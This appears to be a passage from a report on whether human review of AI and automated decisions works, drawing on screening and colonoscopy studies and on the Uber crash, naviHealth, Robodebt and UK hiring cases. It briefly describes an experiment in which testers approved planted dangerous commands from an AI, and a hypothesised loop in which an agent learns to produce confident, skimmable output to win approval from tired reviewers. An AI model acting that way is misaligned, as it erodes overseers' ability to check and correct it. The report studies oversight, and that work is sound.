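| Reason for the low rate | Errors in a sample of files that officers left unchanged | Seeded errors | Doubts that officers record in confidence |
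|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is nearly always right | Few | Officers correct most | Few |
| Officers are not checking | Many | Officers miss most | Few |
| Officers notice errors but feel unable to act | Many | Officers notice them but let many stand | Many |

The sample shows whether errors are getting through. Whoever rechecks the files should not see the AI's recommendation or the officer's decision, because that person may defer to them too. Seeding files with errors gives a catch rate more quickly, but it doesn't show whether an officer missed an error or was afraid to correct it. To find out, the lender would have to ask officers what they noticed and let them answer without risk. It should also count override requests that managers refused or officers withdrew, which Allegheny's figures leave out.

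One of these causes can also lead to another. An officer whose manager keeps refusing her overrides may eventually stop looking for errors. After a year, she would have few doubts to record, and the lender might conclude that she was careless, without realizing that its own managers had discouraged her from checking.

None of these measures shows how much the AI influences the officers. To measure it, the lender could follow Dane County's example and hide the recommendation in a random tenth of files. If officers agreed with the AI on 90 percent of those files and 98 percent of the rest, the recommendation would account for about 8 points of the agreement. To tell whether it improved decisions, the lender would need to know who was right in the files where it changed the officer's decision, and the lender could rarely establish that for refused applicants.

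## Before-and-after studies of reduced staffing and lost skill in medicine

Hospitals can often check whether a decision was right, which lenders seldom can. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a cancer registry shows who developed cancer after doctors had cleared them. A Swedish breast screening programme used AI to cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, and such records showed no sign that more cancers were missed. In Poland, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths than they had before their clinics adopted it.

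### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Many countries are short of radiologists, so Swedish researchers tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial, MASAI, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 to 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks.

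Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. The two arrangements ran at the same time, so a change in staffing or in the women who attended would have affected both groups. In a simple before-and-after comparison, such a change could be mistaken for an effect of the new arrangement.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
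|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The figures for readings, cancers and recalls come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows are the final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

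Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. They are the closest available measure of what the review missed, although in earlier studies only 20 to 30 percent of them had looked highly suspicious on the preceding scan.

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore shows that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) overstates this result by listing a reduction in interval cancers as a key takeaway, although it also quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

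The share of cancers found rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, a statistically significant increase. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, which are among the least likely to be dangerous.

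### Why the smaller review held up

The Swedish programme kept the second reader for the scans that contained most of the cancers. In earlier studies of the same AI, the top-scoring tenth of scans contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening had found. This selection was much better than the loan example required, where reviewing a fifth of the files beat full review if that fifth contained about 36 percent of the errors.

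Low-scoring scans still went to a radiologist, who could catch a cancer the AI had missed. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The programme returned to standard reading for the 342 scans the software failed to process.

The radiologists got the AI's scores and marks in exchange for the second reader. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. The AI may have more than made up for that loss, but the trial can't separate its help from the effect of the cut. A hospital that removed second readers without adding the AI's marks could not rely on this result. The lender, by contrast, gave its officers no new help when it halved their time on every file, including the difficult ones.

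Before the trial, the researchers decided that the new arrangement would fail unless they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18 percent increase, so the arrangement passed narrowly. Because the researchers set the margin in advance, they could not choose one to fit the result.

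They also planned an interim check after 80,000 women, at which the AI group had to have more than three detected cancers per 1,000. The programme usually found five per 1,000. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers thought detection might fall because most scans would have a single reader. The minimum was lenient, since the programme could have missed almost two in five of the cancers it normally finds and still passed. The leniency made no difference here because the actual rate was 6.1, but a limit chosen in advance protects patients only if it is strict enough.

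Measuring rare errors this well required about 100,000 women, and the final results appeared three years after the last of them joined. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI and 16 radiologists, most of whom read thousands of scans a year. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* provides some support from elsewhere, citing non-randomised research in which AI-supported reading raised detection by 17 percent and reduced reading by 34 percent.

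### Worse detection without AI in Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can highlight suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and then used it on some days but not others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors had performed without AI, 795 in the three months or so before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

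Before the four centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per 100 procedures in both periods.

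The strongest objection concerns workload. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those that used AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. The time doctors spent inspecting the bowel would be the best check, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

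The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient had come. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

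Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent from before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. Alternatively, workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

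Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue similarly that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift in so short a time for reasons other than AI. If so, three months is also a short time for AI to erode them. In their reply to letters about the study, printed with the letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they call for better trials and describe the study as hypothesis-generating, which is about as much as its evidence can support.

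### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

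| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is statistically compatible with a true fall to roughly 23 percent, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

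Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish result and theirs could both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. The choice of measure could also explain the difference, since the Norwegian figures leave out the smallest polyps, and in Poland detection of the most dangerous growths did not decline either. AI also did not improve detection by the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have depended on it.

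*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study that covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving when they worked without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill.

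MASAI also provides a rough check for lost skill. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with or without AI. Without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as the programme's usual rate. A large loss of skill would probably have lowered that rate, although the trial wasn't designed to test skill and one reader can catch cancers that the other misses.

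These results make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced doctors who use AI for some months. They provide little evidence about people who use it for every case over many years, or who learn the job with AI from the beginning.

### How skill could fade, and when reviewers need it

Lack of practice is one possible cause, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, but doctors may also search the image differently when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. In another experiment, mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks may recover soon after she stops using it, while one who can no longer recognise a flat growth needs retraining. A drop within three months looks more like a habit than a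 loss of skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues call the shift "skill reallocation" and think it can be harmless, since a doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. They consider it unsafe if a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it. The Polish doctors, however, were already working without AI in almost half of their procedures, so if AI did cause the drop, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

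Reviewers most need their own skill when the system fails. Sometimes the failure is obvious, as with the 342 Swedish scans that the software could not process. More often the AI gives a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. The Polish study is only indirect evidence about oversight because it measured how doctors performed with the AI off, not how many growths they noticed that a working AI had missed.

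Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth. A similar drop at the lender would mean that human review no longer reduced errors. If the lender's officers caught 47 percent of the wrong recommendations instead of 60 percent, and still wrongly changed 2 percent of the correct ones, 403 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong, compared with 400 with no review.

### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

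Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent gathers evidence, weighs it and drafts the result, so its user gets less practice at these tasks. Because the agent seldom needs help, the user also loses track of what it is doing. When she has to judge its work, she relies on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Her approvals may then become training data. An agent trained to win approval from tired people could learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review worse.

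The paper has no experiment of its own. The decline in attention is the step with the most direct support, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands refused fewer of them as a session went on, but their attention may have recovered by the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues also cite several studies of people taking the shortcuts they describe.

There is much less evidence for a lasting loss of ability. The colonoscopy studies come closest to measuring one, and they disagree. The doctors in them were also still doing the work themselves with an AI's help, rather than supervising an agent that did it. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but the recordings don't measure how well those people could later check an essay. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility,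 and research in which users preferred and trusted flattering models makes it plausible.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting could be hard, but it doesn't show that people will fail. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, at least for a simpler kind of AI.

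### How far this applies to office decisions

The case for lost skill in offices rests mostly on analogy. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none would lose the feel for a strategic omission, but it includes no measurements of such a loss. The lawyer gives up more practice than the doctors, who still performed every colonoscopy themselves. But she can reread a clause as often as she likes, while a doctor has to spot a growth on moving video. Knowledge of contracts may fade more slowly than a habit of searching, but the medical studies don't show whether it does.

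MASAI's result is also hard to apply to lending. The lender would need a score that identifies doubtful files as well as the Swedish AI identified cancers, and it could rarely find out which of its refusals were wrong. A false alarm in screening leads to more tests before anyone treats the patient, whereas a wrongly refused applicant may get a refusal letter without any further check.

The trial could still guide a lender that now has two officers read every file and wants to keep the second reader only for risky files. It provides no support for halving the time a single officer has to review files.

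## What investigators found where review was cut or overrides were discouraged

Before the Swedish screening trial removed the second reader from most scans, its researchers decided how many extra missed cancers they would tolerate. Uber, by contrast, had no formal safety plan when it took the second person out of its self-driving test cars, and about five months later one of those cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators could reconstruct that crash from video, phone records and the car's data. Such detailed evidence is rare, and in a dispute about an American insurer, much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and staff accounts.

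### One operator instead of two in Uber's test cars

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested its automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona, with 40 modified Volvos and 254 operators. At first, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to note anything unusual in the car's behavior or the traffic. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars.

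The tablet made note-taking easier, but a lone operator had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her to keep watching.

Uber had some warning that operators were not always watching. It banned phones and had cameras facing the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the ban. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Others probably went undetected, because managers seldom looked at the videos and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The colleague in the next seat was best placed to report one, so removing that colleague probably weakened the video checks too, although the investigators do not make this point. Nobody reported the operator involved in the crash, and the investigators found no sign that Uber reviewed her videos. Uber had rewarded her for her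 overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, when she switched to working alone.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator of a self-driving car was on a route she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take control. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

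The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without a crash.

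In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green disputes the investigators' choice of probable cause. He argues that anyone would have lost vigilance after so many routine trips, and finds it inexplicable that the investigators accepted this but still put the operator first. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it locates the fault in the person's head. The operator's conduct still matters, because streaming a television show is more than a lapse of attention. But 18 colleagues had also broken the phone ban, which suggests that the problem at Uber went beyond one careless employee. Green and the investigators disagree mainly about blame, and neither account supports relying on one unsupervised person to watch a machine that seldom fails.

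It is less certain that a second operator would have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a layer of protection, but it did not test what a second operator would have done that night. Under the old arrangement, the second operator also had a laptop to look at, but would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. The 18 phone violations can't settle the matter because the published total combines months with two operators and months with one.

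Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Without it, safety depended more on the lone operator than it would have in an ordinary Volvo.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people per car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The investigators concluded that the second operator and the new monitoring began to address the weak oversight. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody could tell from a later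 drop in accidents how much the second person had contributed.

### Staff at naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who could take the wheel at any moment, staff at naviHealth reportedly could not get a decision changed even when they saw that an algorithm's prediction was wrong. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages care after hospital stays for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need, including how long they will stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation.

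In 2021, naviHealth employees complained that superiors were refusing their attempts to override the algorithm and pay for longer stays, according to internal messages obtained by the health news outlet STAT (2023). Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. There is less evidence of how freely staff could override the algorithm's predictions before then. Former employees said that naviHealth's focus moved from patient advocacy to performance metrics and short stays after UnitedHealth bought it in 2020.

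STAT later reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm predicted. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, *Denied by AI*, employees who did not follow the predictions almost exactly faced dismissal.

Even if the algorithm is right on average, an employee who judges every case perfectly will usually miss such a target. Suppose she has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and their real needs typically differ from the prediction by 30 percent in either direction. Her total will fall within 1 percent of the prediction only about one time in eight. The margin is four days across all 20 patients, so if one patient needs an extra week, she would have to send someone else home early to meet the target. A company could argue that longer and shorter stays should cancel out, and over thousands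 of patients they might, but one employee has too few patients to rely on that. If the algorithm also tends to predict stays that are too short, the target prevents staff from correcting that error.

These figures are invented, and the target may have applied to groups larger than one employee's caseload. But they illustrate how a target can remove override authority even when no rule forbids overrides. Under the cost-of-override model described earlier, a threat of dismissal strongly deters the employee from overriding.

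UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. naviHealth has described its approach as pairing staff experience with tools like nH Predict, and has stressed the "human touch". That may well describe the formal arrangement accurately, but the staff's formal role gave patients little protection if managers refused exceptions and penalised departures from the prediction.

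STAT's last story in the series was about what it called secret rules, which kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting any rehabilitation. Letting employees extend stays would not have helped these patients.

A class action filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealthcare used a flawed AI program, nH Predict, to deny care to older patients. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin) reported at the time that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. By 29 September 2026 the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a critic of the health insurance industry. Surviving the challenge doesn't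 prove its allegations.

Potter was responding to social media posts that presented the story as new and said the AI had a "90% error rate". If that figure counts only denials that patients appealed, it is not the algorithm's error rate, because patients are more likely to appeal denials that look wrong.

The leaked messages and the reported target are good evidence that staff were under pressure to follow the algorithm, but they do not show how many patients left care too early. Counting them would require naviHealth's records of the longer stays staff requested, the requests managers refused and what happened to those patients afterwards.

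### Robodebt and the end of manual checks

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. Each year it manually reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide details of what it had paid and when. The department could raise a debt only after that. This description comes from the overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, much of which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

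The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. It treated the income figure in tax records as correct unless the benefit recipient could disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If the recipient did not respond, the system divided their earnings evenly among the fortnights in the period their employer had reported, and raised a debt if the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefits they had received.

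Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. If her employer gave the whole year as her period of work, averaging would assign her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She would appear to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits, when she had earned nothing. An officer who asked the employer when she had worked would have found the mistake.

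Robodebt was simple automation and did not use AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. Nor was it a case of automation bias, because its main online phase usually had no reviewer. The department had in effect changed the process so that a debt could go out without anyone's approval. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase. The EU data protection supervisor's description of staff who sent out notices without proper review must therefore concern other parts or versions of the scheme.

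From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told its officers to direct callers to the website. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so recipients with a good explanation often had trouble reaching anyone who could act on it.

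The department had several warnings before this. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other public servants told the commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had decided the cases of 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

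An outside inquiry did not stop the scheme. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the online system's usability and transparency and found that these problems had affected the quality of its decisions (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system*, 2017). But the Ombudsman accepted that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the department, which had paused the system in January, resumed using it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and made no such finding against the other four people it investigated.

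In 2017 the government defended itself partly by claiming that the way it assessed income had not changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (July 2017) distinguished the calculation, which was the same as before, from the information used in it. Officers used to obtain that information from employers, and once they stopped, the same calculation produced different debts.

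In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, and the government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". That is right, but putting people back into the process would not have been enough. In the manual version the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure if the recipient did not respond. An officer who had to apply the averaging rule would have produced the same unlawful debts, but more slowly. Recipients had been safer under the old system because officers had to find out what people had actually earned.

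The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They include a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, publication of the rules behind those decisions, and a body with the power to audit them. The commission also wanted managers to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and to respond to their feedback.

### British employers who said a person was deciding

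Robodebt's designers openly intended to reduce human involvement. In its detailed findings on automated hiring, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported that most employers believed a person was meaningfully involved when the evidence indicated otherwise. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment over about a year. It then wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and they agreed to act on its recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

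An employer can honestly believe that people make its hiring decisions even when software rejects many of the applicants. Employers tend to automate the early stages of hiring, when there are many applications. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and chooses whom to interview. The company can truthfully say that a person makes every job offer, but nobody has considered the other 950 applicants, and their rejections may count as solely automated decisions under the UK's legal test.

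An outsider can learn little about the extent of human oversight from a tool's name. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because many of these systems retain some human involvement. Its own work with employers is a reason for more caution, since the involvement organisations report may not be meaningful.

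The same document cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. Sixty-seven percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported no oversight. The survey covered every kind of AI use, so a firm that reads chatbot-drafted emails before sending them would count as one that checks. The figures are therefore consistent with the findings on recruitment, but they are poor evidence that human review works.

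"Checking" can mean very different things. A loan officer who glances at the AI's recommendation and one who works through the payslips would both say they check it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands could all have truthfully reported that a person authorised the AI's actions, although most approved the dangerous one.

The person who answers a survey may also know the official procedure better than how reviewers actually work. A compliance manager can report that every file gets a review without knowing that officers spend a minute on each. She may have a reason not to check too carefully, because an organisation that admits its review is a formality may have to give people extra rights. Even a careful reviewer usually can't report how many errors she missed, because she would have corrected any she noticed.

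Definitions of automated decision-making also vary. The ICO cites one survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using it. In another, on financial firms, automated decision-making was part of 55 percent of AI applications, but only 2 percent of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The second survey evidently includes systems in which people still take part, while the legal definition requires that there be no meaningful human involvement. The same lender could therefore count as using automated decision-making in the survey but not under the law.

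In announcing its recruitment inquiry, the regulator did not name the employers or explain how it chose them. It also gave no figures for how many suitable candidates the tools rejected, so the evidence that review was weak is stronger than the evidence that weak review caused harm. The inquiry did not track changes over time, so it is unclear whether each employer's review had weakened or had never been real.

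### How the changes compare

| Case | What changed | What was lost | Evidence that the change caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | One operator replaced two | A second observer who could also report phone use | Detailed crash investigation, but no test of what a second operator would have done |
| naviHealth | A target tied stays to the prediction, and senior staff refused exceptions | Authority to extend a stay | Internal messages and staff accounts, but no court ruling and no count of patients harmed |
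| Robodebt | Automatic debts replaced manual reviews | Evidence from employers and a person's decision | Strong findings by a public inquiry, although the averaging rule was also unlawful |
| UK employers | No documented change | A real decision about each applicant | A regulator's findings about involvement, but none about wrong rejections |

More training would not have fixed the first three. Uber's operator had completed a three-week course that prepared trainees for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and investigators ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. The naviHealth employees who complained already thought the algorithm was wrong about their patients. In Robodebt's online phase, the debts usually had no human reviewer who could have been trained.

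The cases also differ in who could have reported the problem. Staff at naviHealth and in the Australian government did complain, so managers there could have learned of it by listening to them. Uber's solo operators had good reason not to report their own phone use, and the UK employers often thought their review was sound. In those settings, a lack of complaints didn't show that review was working, and managers would have had to check the videos or the decisions themselves.

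Uber is the closest match in staffing for the lender that halves its team of officers, but naviHealth may be the better guide to what happens next. With 80 files a day, managers could easily come to see overrides as delays. If they then set a target for agreement with the AI, officers would have less authority as well as less time.

### Failures that nobody investigated, and cuts that did no harm

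Apart from the recruitment inquiry, these cases became public because something went wrong or someone complained. Companies that cut their review without an accident seldom attract investigators. Suppose that cutting review raises the chance of a serious failure from 1 to 3 percent a year. Out of 100 companies that cut it, 97 would still have a year without one, and probably nobody would write about them. The other three would look like proof that cutting review leads to disaster. To work out that the cut had tripled the risk, investigators would also need the number of companies that made it and the failure rate among those that did not.

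There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because many failures of review must go unrecorded, especially where each one does modest harm to someone who can't see how the decision was made. A crash is hard to miss, but a patient who goes home a week early or an applicant whom software ranks 600th may never learn that a person could have decided differently.

Another problem is that investigators know in hindsight which warning mattered. Uber's managers knew of 18 phone violations among more than 250 operators, which may have looked to them like an ordinary disciplinary matter. They did not know that one of the other operators would be watching television when a pedestrian crossed. The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm is much weaker for Robodebt, where lawyers identified the central defect before the scheme began, and for naviHealth, where employees complained about particular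 patients while the decisions were still being made.

An investigation's findings also depend on what the organisation lets investigators see. In 2017, the Ombudsman examined Robodebt and accepted that it was lawful. Six years later, the Royal Commission, which had powers to obtain documents and question officials, found that it had been unlawful from the start. An organisation may pass a review of its safeguards because it chose which documents to hand over.

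## How to assess a change to human review before and after it is made

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars without measuring how well two operators had watched the road, so nobody could tell afterwards how much protection the cars had lost. An organisation planning a similar cut can measure how well its current reviewers perform before it makes the change.

Suppose a council office decides applications for rent support. An AI recommends approving or refusing each one, and a reviewer confirms or changes the recommendation before the applicant gets a letter. Six reviewers, each working 375 minutes a day, handle 500 recommendations a day, so they have an average of 4.5 minutes per case. The council wants the office to take over a neighbouring district's applications just as two reviewers leave. The remaining four would then handle 750 recommendations a day, with an average of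 two minutes per case. Because managers worry about careless overrides, a supervisor would also have to approve each one.

Companies that run chemical plants and oil rigs have long faced decisions like this. In 1992, a fire killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch works in Castleford, England, while a vessel was being cleaned. After a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had organised the cleaning, and they reported to an overworked area manager. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites the fire in its 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. The guidance advises employers to work out who does what before and after a change, take measurements beforehand, introduce the change in phases and be ready to reverse it.

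HSE adds on its web page *Why is organisational change an issue?* that companies usually analyse staff cuts less thoroughly than changes to equipment. Newer industry guidance, the Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), also covers reorganisations that follow from new technology. HSE supports its advice with accidents and its own experience, not with trials, and wrote it for sites where a mistake can kill. But the rent-support office has a similar problem, because a weaker review may cause harm slowly and without anyone noticing.

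### Describing the review as reviewers actually do it

Officially, every reviewer reads every application. To check what happens in practice, the office asks someone from another department to sit beside each reviewer for a few hours. She notices that reviewers open the applicant's documents when the AI recommends a refusal, but usually skim the file when it recommends an approval. Everyone also takes doubtful files to the same two colleagues, both of whom are about to leave, and no job description mentions this help. HSE warns that sites often depend on such informal knowledge and lose it unless they deliberately record it.

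The observer should describe each type of case separately, because a description of the typical case can hide differences in how cases are reviewed. In its work on recruitment, the ICO found that a manager might weigh up a successful candidate's score and answers but reject a low scorer with a click.

She also times the work. Reviewers spend an average of four minutes on a case they leave unchanged and 14 minutes on one they override, because an override requires them to find the right answer and explain it. They override 5 percent of the recommendations, so the average across all cases is 4.5 minutes.

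### How the parts of the plan make one another worse

The plan explicitly makes three of the five changes that can weaken a review: the team shrinks and loses its informal advisers, each reviewer's workload rises from 83 cases a day to 188, and the escalation path becomes stricter. If the neighbouring district has its own rules on rent support, the reviewers also need training that nobody has planned. The approval boundary stays the same for now, but a manager with a growing backlog may be tempted to send out approvals unreviewed. The office should assess any move to unreviewed approvals as a separate change.

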